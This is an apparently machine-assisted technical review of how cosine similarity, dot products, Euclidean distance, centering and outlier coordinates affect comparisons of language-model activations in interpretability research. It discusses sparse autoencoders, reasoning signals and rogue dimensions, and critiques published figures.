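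In a short run at layer 27, an SAE using pure cosine without any scale explained only 0.9% of the variance, and 97% of its features stopped firing. A cosine can't exceed 1, while the activations at that layer have norms of about 400, so the SAE couldn't rebuild them at full size. Another variant selected features by cosine and then scaled the reconstruction to the norm of x. It explained 76.7% of the variance and reached an accuracy of 0.783 at layer 18. An SAE therefore needs a vector's length to rebuild it, but not to choose which features are present.

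### Where the gain in accuracy comes from

Naihin and Stambler believe that the dot-product SAE fails to learn many concepts because features that detect length take up its dictionary. To show this, they paired its features with those of the cosine SAE that has separate exponents. Two features counted as a pair if they fired on the same tokens (a correlation of at least 0.7) and their decoder vectors had a cosine above 0.7. The dot-product SAE had 55,789 unpaired features, and 86% of their activity fell on the quarter of tokens with the highest norms, compared with 57% for the cosine SAE's unpaired features. When they restricted both SAEs to the 8,661 paired features, the gap in accuracy shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0.

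Another of their experiments suggests a different explanation. They trained an SAE with each score on 50 million tokens, then kept the weights fixed and switched the scores:

| SAE trained with | Accuracy when scored by dot product | Accuracy when scored by cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.694 | 0.763 |
| Cosine | 0.698 | 0.766 |

Accuracy depended almost entirely on the score used for reading the SAE, and hardly at all on the one used in training. The dot-product SAE had apparently learned useful directions after all, and cosine made them usable. The pairing test could easily miss this. It requires two features to fire on the same tokens, which two features with identical directions may not do if one uses a dot product and the other a cosine. A language model that judged whether features had a predictable meaning also found similar rates in all three SAEs, between 19% and 21%, which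 doesn't suggest that one of them consists mostly of length detectors. (Naihin and Stambler acknowledge that the unpaired features may encode information their eight datasets don't cover.)

The switched scores are the paper's most useful result for choosing a similarity measure, because only the score changes and the weights stay the same. They also fit the algebra. When an SAE ranks features for one token, ‖x‖ multiplies every dot product equally and doesn't affect the order. Length matters when we compare the same feature across tokens, as a classifier must do. Giving every token its own fixed number of features, so that tokens no longer compete, reduced cosine's advantage from 11.8 points to 7.1. But the advantage was 13.7 points with a selection rule that also keeps large negative scores.

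I would be less sure about the matched reconstruction.

On the quarter of tokens with the highest norms, the dot-product SAE had a variance explained of −184, so its squared error was about 185 times the variance within that quarter. Naihin and Stambler explain that this variance is small compared with the total. But the overall variance explained was 0.770, and if both figures came from the same tokens, the quarter's variance would have to be below 0.5% of the total. That seems implausible for the longest vectors, so the figures may come from different samples.

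Cosine's advantage is not consistent. On sentiment in Amazon reviews, the dot-product SAE scored 0.915, the version with separate exponents 0.880, and the version with a shared exponent 0.924. In Gemma-2-2B, the overall gain was only 3.4 points.

Cosine's advantage also disappeared in the deep layers of three models with LayerNorm. The clearest evidence comes from a test in which Naihin and Stambler removed a feature's direction from a token's activation and measured how much the model's output changed. They checked whether the cosine or the dot product between the activation and that direction better predicted the size of the change. In Pythia-2.8B, cosine was the better predictor for nearly all features at layer 8 but for only 40% at layer 24. In Qwen3-8B, that share rose instead, from about 44% at layer 9 to 78% at layer 27. The test somewhat favours the dot product, because it equals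 the length of what they removed.

They suggest that LayerNorm preserves some information about length when it subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This is doubtful, because doubling a vector leaves LayerNorm's output practically the same. They did not test the explanation and call the question open.

### Movement during reasoning

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, reached a conclusion that seems to favour Euclidean distance. They asked whether one can tell from a model's activations that it is solving a problem correctly. At each layer, they measured the distance between the activation vectors of successive tokens in the model's solution, then averaged these distances over tokens and layers. They also tried cosine similarity in place of distance.

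They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher value than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A useless measure has an AUROC of 0.5. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers:

| Problems | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Cosine with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
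| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Furuya and Tanimura conclude from the low cosine AUROCs that the signal lies mainly in the magnitude of the movement rather than its direction. But the cosine column appears to score similarity, which falls as movement increases. If so, an AUROC of 0.16 means that correct solutions usually had lower cosines between successive tokens than incorrect ones, so their activations turned more. Reversing the sign, as the last column does, makes cosine slightly better than distance on GSM8K and 3 to 5 points worse on the other datasets. Distance still performs better overall, but by much less than the published comparison suggests.

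The two measures also agree where the pattern fails. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which isn't a reasoning model, correct solutions involved less movement by either measure, with an AUROC on GSM8K of 0.33 for distance and 0.67 for cosine similarity. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave similar results on both sets of mathematics problems. On GPQA-Diamond, which requires specialist knowledge as well as reasoning, both measures predicted correctness poorly for most models. For Qwen3-8B, treating solutions with fewer tokens as more likely to be correct worked about as well as using distance, with an AUROC of 0.83 on GSM8K and 0.70 on MATH-500.

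It is also unclear where the remaining advantage of distance comes from. Distance can be larger in correct solutions because the vectors turn more, are longer throughout, or change length from token to token. Calculating the two parts of the identity separately would distinguish a change in length from a turn, and recording the average norm would show whether the vectors are longer throughout. The paper's CoE-R baseline combines a "magnitude" change with an angle, but its magnitude is the Euclidean distance, which already includes the turn.

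### When the dot product is the right quantity

The dot product is the right measure of how much a vector contributes to a result when the network computes that result with a dot product, though it is a poor measure of resemblance between vectors of different lengths. Logits are the main example. Suppose the output weights for some token are u = (1, 0), and two parts of the network add (6, 8) and (0.5, 0) to the final vector. Ignoring the final normalization, they contribute 6 and 0.5 to the logit, for a total of 6.5. Their cosines with u are 0.6 and 1, so ranking by cosine puts the smaller contribution first. The cosines also don't add up to the total.

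This question came up in an online discussion of a GPT-2 neuron that promotes the token " an". The researchers who studied the neuron compared its output weights with token vectors. They said they used dot products because these give the neuron's effect on the logits. A reader objected that if the size of the output weights counts, the size of the input weights should too. The researchers agreed and suggested multiplying their score by the neuron's average squared input weight.

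The formula for an MLP shows why the objection is right. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write the output of an MLP that reads a vector h as

MLP(h) = σ(k₁·h) v₁ + σ(k₂·h) v₂ + …

where kᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, vᵢ holds its output weights, and σ is a non-linear function. The neuron's direct contribution to a logit is therefore σ(kᵢ·h) times vᵢ·u. The dot product vᵢ·u gives only the effect per unit of activation, so a neuron with a large vᵢ·u that barely fires contributes little. Recording how strongly the neuron fires on real text would answer the reader's objection more directly than a correction based on its weights.

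The final normalization adds a complication. With RMSNorm, and ignoring the tiny ε, the logit of a token with output weights u is

logit = √d · ‖γ ⊙ u‖ · cos(x, γ ⊙ u)

where x is the final residual stream and γ holds the learned scales. If we follow one token's logit across many positions in a text, everything except the cosine is constant, so ranking the positions by logit is the same as ranking them by this cosine. The norm ‖γ ⊙ u‖ matters when we compare the logits of different tokens at one position. To compare contributions from parts of the network across positions, one has to divide each by the RMS of the final vector at its position.

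Shafran and colleagues chose cosine for a different task. They looked for groups of neurons that fire together and tested whether each group represents a concept. For every group they compared its vector f with the activations in five sentences about the concept and five neutral ones, then took the logarithm of the ratio between the two average scores. If the scores are dot products, the ratio is

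(sum of ‖x‖ cos θ over the concept activations) / (sum of ‖y‖ cos φ over the neutral activations)

assuming equal numbers of each. The norm of f cancels, but the norms of the activations don't. Suppose every activation has a cosine of 0.3 with f, but those in the concept sentences have norm 20 and those in the neutral sentences norm 10. The dot products give a ratio of 2, which looks like evidence for the concept, while the cosines give a ratio of 1. Because each method in their comparison had its own sentences, such differences in norm could have made one method look better than another.

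### Comparing layers whose norms differ

Norms differ much more between layers than between most tokens within a layer. Naihin and Stambler give typical norms in Qwen3-8B of about 58 at layer 9 and 407 at layer 27. With these norms, the distance between one token's vectors at the two layers ranges from 407 − 58 = 349 if the direction is unchanged to 407 + 58 = 465 if it has reversed. Two unrelated tokens at layer 9, with vectors at right angles, are only 82 apart. Raw distance between layers is therefore a poor indicator of whether the content of a vector has changed, whereas cosine measures how far the vector has turned.

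Euclidean distances are also hard to compare across layers. Two vectors at right angles are 82 apart at layer 9 and 576 apart at layer 27, so a threshold for "close" at one layer is useless at the other. Dividing all distances at a layer by its average norm solves this and, unlike cosine, preserves differences in length between tokens. Comparisons between models need the same correction, since the average norm at layer 8 of Mistral-7B is only 6.3.

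Averaging raw distances over layers gives more weight to layers with long vectors. For the same angle, a layer with norms of 407 contributes seven times as much as one with norms of 58. Furuya and Tanimura's main score, StALT, makes this imbalance much larger by weighting the movement between successive tokens at each layer by exp(Δ/τ). Here Δ is the Euclidean distance between the token's vectors at that layer and the previous layer, and τ is a constant they set to 1. A layer whose Δ is larger by 10 gets about 22,000 times the weight.

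For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the AUROC of StALT was 0.7416 for every τ tested up to 10, and also in the limit where only the layer with the largest Δ counts. The paper presents this as robustness to the choice of τ. It also suggests that a single layer received nearly all the weight at each token. Selecting a layer helped here, since equal weights gave only 0.67. But a layer can have the largest Δ because its vectors are long rather than because it turns them furthest. Dividing each Δ by the norm of the vector entering the layer would show which of the two the score reflects.

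## Subtracting the mean before taking a cosine

Dividing by norms corrects for differences in length, but not for an offset that all the vectors share. Adding (10, 10) to every vector in the earlier example pushed all three cosines above 0.99. Real activations often contain an offset like this, because their average over many inputs is far from zero. Centering removes the offset by subtracting the dataset's average activation from every activation before taking the cosine.

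### How a shared mean raises cosines

Write one activation as a = μ + z, where μ is the average over some dataset and z is the activation's deviation from it. Write a second as b = μ + w. Then

a·b = ‖μ‖² + μ·z + μ·w + z·w

If we draw a and b independently, the last three terms average zero, so the average dot product is ‖μ‖². The average squared norm is ‖μ‖² + v, where v is the total variance, meaning the average of ‖z‖². Dividing the first by the second gives

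average cosine ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + v)

This is an approximation because it replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages. It works well if the activations have similar norms, but badly if a few have much larger norms than the rest. Dividing every vector by its norm, averaging the results and squaring the length of that average gives the exact mean cosine over all pairs (including each vector paired with itself, which hardly matters in a large sample). This takes one pass through the data instead of millions of comparisons.

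Suppose the mean μ has ‖μ‖² = 9, and every deviation z from it has ‖z‖² = 1 and is perpendicular to μ. Random pairs of activations then have an average cosine of 0.9. Two activations that deviate in opposite directions, μ + z and μ − z, could be (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is 9 − 1 = 8 and each has a squared norm of 10, so their cosine is 0.8. Subtracting the mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

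Whenever the deviations are equally long and perpendicular to μ, the two cosines are related by

cos(a, b) = ρ + (1 − ρ) cos(z, w), with ρ = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + v)

With ρ = 0.9, centered cosines from −1 to 1 correspond to uncentered cosines from 0.8 to 1. In this idealized case, centering makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change the order of the pairs, so every vector keeps the same nearest neighbours. Centering changes the rankings only if the deviations differ in length or partly point along μ.

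When μ is much longer than the deviations, there is a second useful approximation:

1 − cos(a, b) ≈ ‖z − w‖² / (2‖μ‖²)

Here z and w are only the deviations' components perpendicular to μ. So when the mean is large, uncentered cosine behaves much like Euclidean distance. It depends on both the distance and the direction of each activation from the mean, whereas centered cosine depends only on the direction.

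Subtracting the mean, (3, 0), from both (3, 1) and (3, −1) changes their dot product from 8 to −1 but leaves the Euclidean distance between them at 2, as subtracting any other vector from both would.

Centering can change a ranking by dot product only if we center the query. Subtracting the mean μ from the candidates lowers all their dot products with a query q by q·μ, so the ranking stays the same. For the same reason, subtracting the average output-weight vector from every token's output weights leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. Subtracting μ from the query lowers its dot product with each candidate b by μ·b, which differs between candidates and can reorder them.

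### How large the mean is in real models

Activations are anisotropic if randomly paired vectors have an average cosine well above zero. Ethayarajh documented this in language models in 2019, and it is now a standard reason for centering. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, cite that work to explain why they center before computing any of their metrics. They also published the lengths needed to apply the formula. For each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, they averaged the token's activations over a large body of web text. They then measured the length of the overall mean of these averages, and their typical distance from it:

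| Model and layer | Length of the mean | Average distance from the mean | Average cosine implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, input | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2 2B, input | 25.5 | 78.3 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 96.2 | 64.7 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.70 |

The values in the last column are slightly too high because they use the square of the average distance, which is never larger than the average squared distance. Even so, the same cosine means different things at different layers. A value of 0.65 would be far above average at Gemma's input and slightly below average at layer 12.

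These estimates are for averaged vectors, and individual activations should have lower cosines. Averaging m unrelated activations leaves the mean μ unchanged but divides the variance v by m. If ‖μ‖² = v, single activations have an average cosine of 0.5, while averages of 100 unrelated activations have an average cosine of 0.99. Tokens from the same text are related, so the effect is weaker for real documents, but if each document is represented by the average of its token activations, the uncentered cosine between any two documents should still be high.

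Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, measured the effect of centering while studying archetypal SAEs, which restrict each dictionary vector to a weighted average of fixed reference points, usually the centers of clusters of activations. Fel and colleagues, who invented the method, had reported that separate training runs produced similar dictionaries, as measured by cosine. Brzozowski and Chung worried that cluster centers might look similar just because they share a mean. Centering reduced the average cosine between cluster centers from 0.362 to 0.002 in layer 6 of the language model Pythia-160m, and from 0.298 to −0.001 in the vision model DinoV2.

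Their comparison of uncentered cluster centers to the stars of a distant galaxy, which all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth, exaggerates these particular results. A cosine of 0.362 corresponds to an angle of 69 degrees, and by the formula, the mean in Pythia was only about three quarters as long as a typical deviation from it. The comparison fits the last layer of GPT-2 much better.

Once the mean is zero, the formula gives an average cosine of about zero whatever the shape of the data, so the near-zero averages don't show that the centers spread evenly in all directions, which the paper suggests they might. For example, if half the deviations were z and the other half −z, all the vectors would lie on one line, yet their average cosine would still be about zero.

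Without centering, two centers seem closer by 0.30 to 0.36 on average, but not in every case, as Brzozowski and Chung write. In the idealized case above, a shared mean multiplies every cosine distance by 1 − ρ, so with ρ = 0.362 all distances shrink by 36%. The distance between two unrelated dictionary vectors would fall from 1 to 0.64, but the distance between two that nearly match would fall only from 0.10 to 0.064. Comparisons between training runs mostly involve pairs that nearly match.

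Most of the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs came from giving both runs the same starting point, not from the shared mean. With centering applied, the average cosine distance between matched dictionary vectors from two runs in DinoV2 was 0.243 for archetypal SAEs, 0.433 for ordinary SAEs with random starting points, and 0.068 for ordinary SAEs that started from the same cluster centers. Brzozowski and Chung also found that Fel and colleagues' paper describes standardizing the activations, which includes centering, but the public code neither standardizes nor centers them. Readers may need to check the code as well as the paper to interpret a published cosine.

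### Two operations called centering

In a table of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron, subtracting the dataset's mean vector gives each column a mean of zero, while LayerNorm's mean subtraction gives each row a mean of zero. When each row has a mean of zero, the cosine of two rows is their Pearson correlation.

Subtracting the dataset mean and subtracting each vector's own average can give opposite results. For the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), with dataset mean (3, 0), subtracting the dataset mean gives a cosine of −1. Subtracting each vector's own average, which is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, gives (1, −1) and (2, −2), with a cosine of 1. This second cosine is the Pearson correlation. The example is extreme because the Pearson correlation of vectors with two coordinates can only be 1 or −1, but the two operations differ in any number of dimensions.

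Subtracting a vector's own average from each of its entries removes only the component along (1, 1, …, 1). If the mean activation μ pointed in a random direction in 768 dimensions, this would remove about 1/768 of its squared length and leave the anisotropy almost unchanged. Pearson correlation, which is the cosine after this subtraction, still makes sense in a model with LayerNorm. Ignoring the learned scales and shifts, the Pearson correlation of two residual-stream vectors equals the cosine of their LayerNorm outputs. This isn't true of RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction.

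Pearson correlation is more useful for comparing columns, where each vector holds one neuron's activations over many inputs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines which scores can be used to judge whether a description of a neuron, such as "red wings", is correct. One option is to label each image in a set 1 if it contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, then take the cosine between these labels and the neuron's activations on the same images.

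They tested this on a network trained on bird photographs, in which each neuron in one layer represents a known concept. They scored every neuron-concept pair and calculated the AUPRC, which is 1 if all correct pairs outrank all wrong ones and close to 0 for guessing. Then they added 1 to every activation and repeated the test. According to their table, cosine's AUPRC fell from 0.8985, the best of all the scores, to 0.0443, the worst. Pearson correlation stayed at 0.8883.

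The paper's text instead gives a drop from 99.07% to 0.93%, citing the same table. Both pairs of numbers show cosine scoring collapsing, but the table's pair is probably the one to use for this test, since it matches the difference of 0.8542 printed beside it. It isn't clear where the text's pair comes from.

If the added constant is large compared with the original activations, every neuron's vector is close to a multiple of (1, 1, …, 1). Its cosine with the labels of a concept present in a fraction p of the images is then about √p. A concept found in half the images scores about 0.71 with every neuron, and one found in 1% of them scores about 0.10, so the most common concepts score highest regardless of what the neuron responds to.

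It is less clear how often this happens without an artificial shift. Cosine had an average AUPRC of 0.867 over all the networks Oikarinen and colleagues tested, just behind Pearson correlation at 0.877. They still recommend Pearson correlation, partly because a neuron's average activation has no function of its own and the next layer's constants could absorb it. That reasoning holds if the next layer takes weighted sums of the activations directly, but it doesn't quite hold for the residual stream, because RMSNorm divides by a norm that includes the mean's contribution.

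### When centering lowered the agreement

Centering doesn't always make cosines track meaning better, even though anisotropy is a reason to distrust the size of an uncentered cosine. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) provides a counterexample using 169 demographic groups, each defined by two attributes, such as age 18–29 and Democrat. For every pair of groups, Robbani measured how differently they answered Pew survey questions. The corresponding distance in Mistral-7B was 1 − cos θ between the activations at the last token of prompts describing the two groups. A high rank correlation between the two sets of distances would mean that the model places groups with similar opinions close together.

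These activations had a very large shared mean. The length of their average was 0.95 times their average length. If the norms are similar, the formula gives an average cosine of about 0.95² ≈ 0.90, or a cosine distance of 0.10, and the median distance Robbani reports for layer 17 is indeed 0.10. One might expect centering to help a lot here. The correlations with the survey at that layer were:

| Groups compared | Without centering | With centering |
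|---|---|---|
| All 169 together | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Groups defined by age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Groups defined by education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Groups defined by race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

Centering improved the correlation over all groups by 0.07 to 0.16 at every layer, but lowered it within each of the three types of group Robbani tested, out of six in the study. The overall correlation includes pairs such as "Asian and Hindu" against "age 18–29 and Democrat", whose prompts name different attributes. Distances between such pairs partly reflect the wording of the prompts, and Robbani attributes the overall gain to the scales of the different types becoming more alike after centering. For that reason, the rest of the study uses uncentered cosine and compares groups only within a type.

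The losses within types may occur because centering removes information about how far each group lies from the average. With a mean this large, uncentered cosine is close to a Euclidean distance between the groups' deviations from the average, so it depends on the lengths of those deviations, while centered cosine depends only on their directions. The lengths would be useful if groups with unusual opinions also lie unusually far from the average. Repeating the comparison with Euclidean distance, which centering doesn't change, would be a simple check.

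The drops are also small, between 0.036 and 0.080, and the three types contain only 18, 33 and 30 groups. The race and religion correlation was already close to zero before centering. Robbani's choice of activations affected the correlations far more than centering did. For groups defined by religion and party, the best correlation from the residual stream was 0.26, while the outputs of single attention heads reached at least 0.50, even after a correction for picking the best of 1,024 heads.

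However, Robbani subtracted the mean of all 169 groups rather than the mean of each type. The groups defined by age and party therefore still share an offset, which is the difference between their own mean and the overall mean. So the result is evidence against centering on a broad mean when the comparison is narrow, but it doesn't show whether centering each type on its own mean would help.

### Choosing the reference dataset

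The same issue arises whenever the vectors being compared come from a particular subset of the data used to compute the mean. Suppose a researcher subtracts the mean of general web text from activations on French sentences. The French activations still share an offset δ, the difference between the French mean and the web mean. If ‖δ‖² = 4 and the French activations have a total variance of 6 around their own mean, two random French sentences will have a cosine of about 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4. This is the right answer if the researcher wants to know whether sentences resemble each other more than random web text does, since being in French is a real resemblance. If the researcher wants to know which French sentences resemble each other, subtracting the French mean makes more sense.

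Taking the mean from the very vectors under comparison causes trouble if there are only a few of them. The deviations of n vectors from their own mean add up to zero. If they are equally long, this forces their average cosine to be

−1 / (n − 1)

Subtracting the mean of two vectors from each of them always makes their cosine −1, whatever they represent. If the centered vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs is −0.5 for three vectors and would be about −0.06 for the 18 groups defined by age and party, which is harmless for most purposes. Someone comparing a handful of prompts needs a mean from a larger, separate sample.

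That sample doesn't have to be huge. A mean estimated from N independent activations has an expected squared error of v/N, which leaves an average cosine of about 1/N, or 0.001 for N = 1,000. Tokens from one document are not independent, so a thousand tokens from many documents give a better estimate than a thousand from a single article. In practice, the kind of text sampled matters more than the amount.

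A few very long vectors can also distort the mean. The first token of a prompt, for example, can have an enormous norm. If every prompt has 100 tokens and its first token has norm 3,000, always in the same direction, then first tokens contribute a vector of length 30 to the mean. Centering then subtracts this vector from the other 99 tokens too. If those tokens had a mean of zero and typical norms of 50 before centering, unrelated ones would have an average cosine of about 900 / (900 + 2,500) ≈ 0.26 afterward. Leaving first tokens out of the mean avoids this. Large values in single coordinates can also dominate μ, and centering doesn't remove the variance in those coordinates.

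When comparing two sets of vectors, one can also subtract each set's own mean. Adler and colleagues did this with their predicted and true vectors when they predicted the average activation of each token, layer by layer, from averaged attention patterns. This prevents a prediction from scoring well merely because it includes the shared offset. But predictions that all differ from the true vectors by the same constant vector would still get a perfect score. The method therefore suits the study of how tokens lie relative to each other, but it would hide an error in the position of the whole set. Subtracting the true mean from both sets would reveal that error.

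### Activations close to the mean

Subtracting the mean can make two nearly identical vectors point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1) are only 0.2 apart and have a cosine of 0.998. After subtracting their mean, (3, 0), they have a cosine of −1. The result is also sensitive to errors in the mean. If the mean were estimated as (3, 0.2), an error of 0.2, the centered vectors would be (0, −0.1) and (0, −0.3), and their cosine would be 1.

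This is the earlier problem with short vectors, except that here the original activations can be long, so checking their norms doesn't reveal it. The norms to check, and if necessary to filter by, are those after centering. For an average over many pairs, another option is to weight each centered cosine by the product of the two norms:

weighted average = (sum of z·w) / (sum of ‖z‖‖w‖)

Pairs close to the mean then contribute little.

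Adler and colleagues took a similar precaution with their measure of relative error. They divided the total error over all tokens by the total distance from the mean, instead of averaging a separate ratio for each token. Suppose two predictions are each off by 1, for tokens at distances 10 and 0.1 from the mean. The separate ratios are 0.1 and 10, which average about 5, while dividing the totals gives 2/10.1 ≈ 0.2. Their centered cosine, however, is a plain average over tokens, so a token near the mean counts as much as any other.

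## When a few coordinates decide the score

Centering removes an offset that all activations share, but it doesn't change how much each coordinate varies. In many language models, one to three coordinates out of hundreds or thousands have such large values that they mostly determine the cosine and the Euclidean distance between activations. These coordinates are called outlier or rogue dimensions.

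### Splitting a cosine by coordinate

A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate. For activation vectors u and v, coordinate i contributes

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖)

The vectors u = (10, 1, 2) and v = (10, 2, −1) both have a squared norm of 105, so their three coordinates contribute 100/105, 2/105 and −2/105 to the cosine similarity, or about 0.952, 0.019 and −0.019. The last two contributions cancel, so the whole cosine of 0.952 comes from the first coordinate. Without that coordinate, the vectors would be (1, 2) and (2, −1), which are at right angles.

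A coordinate can contribute this much without affecting the ranking. Suppose the first coordinate is 10 for every input. Then u has a cosine of 1 with itself, 0.952 with v, and 0.905 with (10, −1, −2), which is u with the signs of its last two coordinates flipped. All three scores are high, but the last two coordinates alone would give the same order. The constant 10 is a shared mean confined to one coordinate, and centering removes it.

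Now suppose the first coordinate is 10 for half the inputs and −10 for the other half. The vector (−10, 1, 2) matches u in both other coordinates but has a cosine of −0.905 with u, while (10, −1, −2) differs from u in both and scores 0.905. The sign of the first coordinate determines the ranking. Centering doesn't help, because the coordinate's mean is already zero. The average cosine of random pairs can also be close to zero, so a check for anisotropy would not detect the problem.

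A coordinate doesn't need most of the variance to have this effect. If the activations are centered and their coordinates are uncorrelated, the dot product of two independently drawn activations z and w has variance

Var(z·w) = σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i. Suppose one of 768 coordinates has a larger variance than the rest, which are all equal. If it holds 1% of the total variance, it accounts for 7% of the variation in dot products. At 3% of the total it accounts for 42%, and at 10% for 90%.

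### Timkey and van Schijndel's measurements

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured these contributions in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four language models that each have 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They ran random Wikipedia articles through the models, drew 500,000 pairs of tokens and averaged each coordinate's contribution to the cosine.

They then removed the coordinates with the largest average contributions and recomputed all the cosines. The squared correlation between the old and new cosines, r², is the share of the variation in the original scores that the remaining coordinates can explain. If r² is close to 1, the removed coordinates hardly mattered to the ranking. The table gives some of the more extreme layers, with word2vec, an older model that has one fixed vector per word, for comparison:

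| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | r² without it | r² without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 | 0.993 |

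In layer 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate supplies over 99% of the average cosine. In layer 12, removing one coordinate leaves almost nothing of the original ranking. (The published results for removing three and five coordinates are identical in every transformer layer, so one of those columns is probably a copy.)

The dominant coordinate in XLNet's last layer has a mean of 180. The other 767 coordinates average −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77, so their squares add up to about 460. If the dominant coordinate were constant, the average cosine would be about 180² / (180² + 460) ≈ 0.99. The measured average is only 0.884, so the coordinate must vary a lot between tokens, and it therefore determines the order of the scores as well as raising them.

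Much of this variation reflects position and punctuation. The outlier dimensions respond strongly to the first token of an input and to full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the first tokens of two inputs have an average cosine similarity above 0.99 whatever the words are, while tokens elsewhere average 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa.

The outlier dimensions had also distorted earlier research. Ethayarajh had found that in late layers of GPT-2, two uses of the same word were hardly more similar than two random words. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates, uses of the same word were clearly more similar than random words in every layer. The average cosine of random pairs also fell to 0.25 or less in every layer, so the anisotropy came mostly from those five coordinates.

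Euclidean distance doesn't avoid the problem. In layer 9 of GPT-2, removing the three coordinates with the highest variance left an r² of only 0.002 for distance, while removing the three largest contributors to cosine left 0.490. In the last layer of BERT, however, removing one coordinate left 0.990 for distance and 0.213 for cosine. Only these two models provide separate evidence on distance, because the published distance figures for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to the cosine figures. The paper's claim that Euclidean distance in XLNet measures a single coordinate relies on those repeated figures.

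### Large coordinates with little effect on the output

These scores may be defensible if the model itself relies on the same few coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this in the last four layers of each model. They fixed one coordinate at zero by setting its LayerNorm scale and shift to zero, then used KL divergence to measure how much the predicted probabilities changed.

In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had very little influence on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Outlier dimensions often affected the output more than ordinary ones, but not in proportion to their share of the cosine.

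A simple explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that all tokens have nearly the same output weight for such a coordinate. The coordinate would then raise all the logits about equally and leave the probabilities almost unchanged.

Outlier dimensions can still be useful. Kovaleva and colleagues reported in 2021 that removing them from BERT harms the model. A coordinate may also matter in a middle layer but no longer at the end of the network. The ablations show only that a coordinate's size is a poor guide to its importance.

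### Four repairs

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four ways to reduce the influence of outlier dimensions.

One is centering alone. Standardization centers each coordinate and then divides it by its standard deviation over the dataset:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

In the earlier example with a first coordinate of ±10, suppose the other two coordinates have a standard deviation of 1. Standardization divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the other two at the same scale. The cosine of u with (−10, 1, 2) rises from −0.905 to 0.67, and its cosine with (10, −1, −2) falls from 0.905 to −0.67. The second and third coordinates now determine which vector is more similar to u.

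Component removal, which Mu and Viswanath proposed in 2018 as "all-but-the-top", starts by centering. It then finds the directions along which the data vary most, called principal components, and subtracts each activation's projection onto the top few:

x′ = z − (z·p₁)p₁ − … − (z·p_k)p_k

Here z is the centered activation and p₁ to p_k are the components, each with norm 1. Mu and Viswanath suggested removing about d/100 of them, which is 7 for d = 768. Unlike standardization, removing components works even if the dominant direction is spread over many coordinates. For example, if the data vary greatly along (1, 1, …, 1), all the coordinates may have the same standard deviation, and dividing by it only rescales the activations.

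Rank correlation replaces each coordinate with its rank within its own vector, then takes the Pearson correlation of the two lists of ranks. This is Spearman's correlation, which Zhelezniak and colleagues suggested for word vectors in 2019. It needs no reference dataset. An outlier dimension still tends to get the top or bottom rank, but its contribution can't exceed

3(d − 1) / (d(d + 1))

which is about 0.004 for d = 768.

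To test which repair makes the scores better reflect word meaning, Timkey and van Schijndel compared the model's similarity scores with human ratings for 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. They computed the scores from each word's activations, averaged over 200 to 500 sentences.

| Repair | Agreement with human ratings, compared with plain cosine |
|---|---|
| Centering | Better in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
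| Standardization | Better in all but the early layers of BERT, and the best overall |
| Removing 7 components | Generally better, but still poor in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 |
| Rank correlation | Better in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardization or component removal |

Centering failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet because the outlier dimensions there have very high variance as well as large means. Subtracting the mean lowered the average cosine, but one to three coordinates still determined which pairs scored high.

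How well component removal works depends on how many components are removed. In RoBERTa's last layer, removing one worked better than removing seven. In GPT-2's last layer, removing components didn't help much, however many were removed. Standardization did help in that layer, so the information about word meaning was present.

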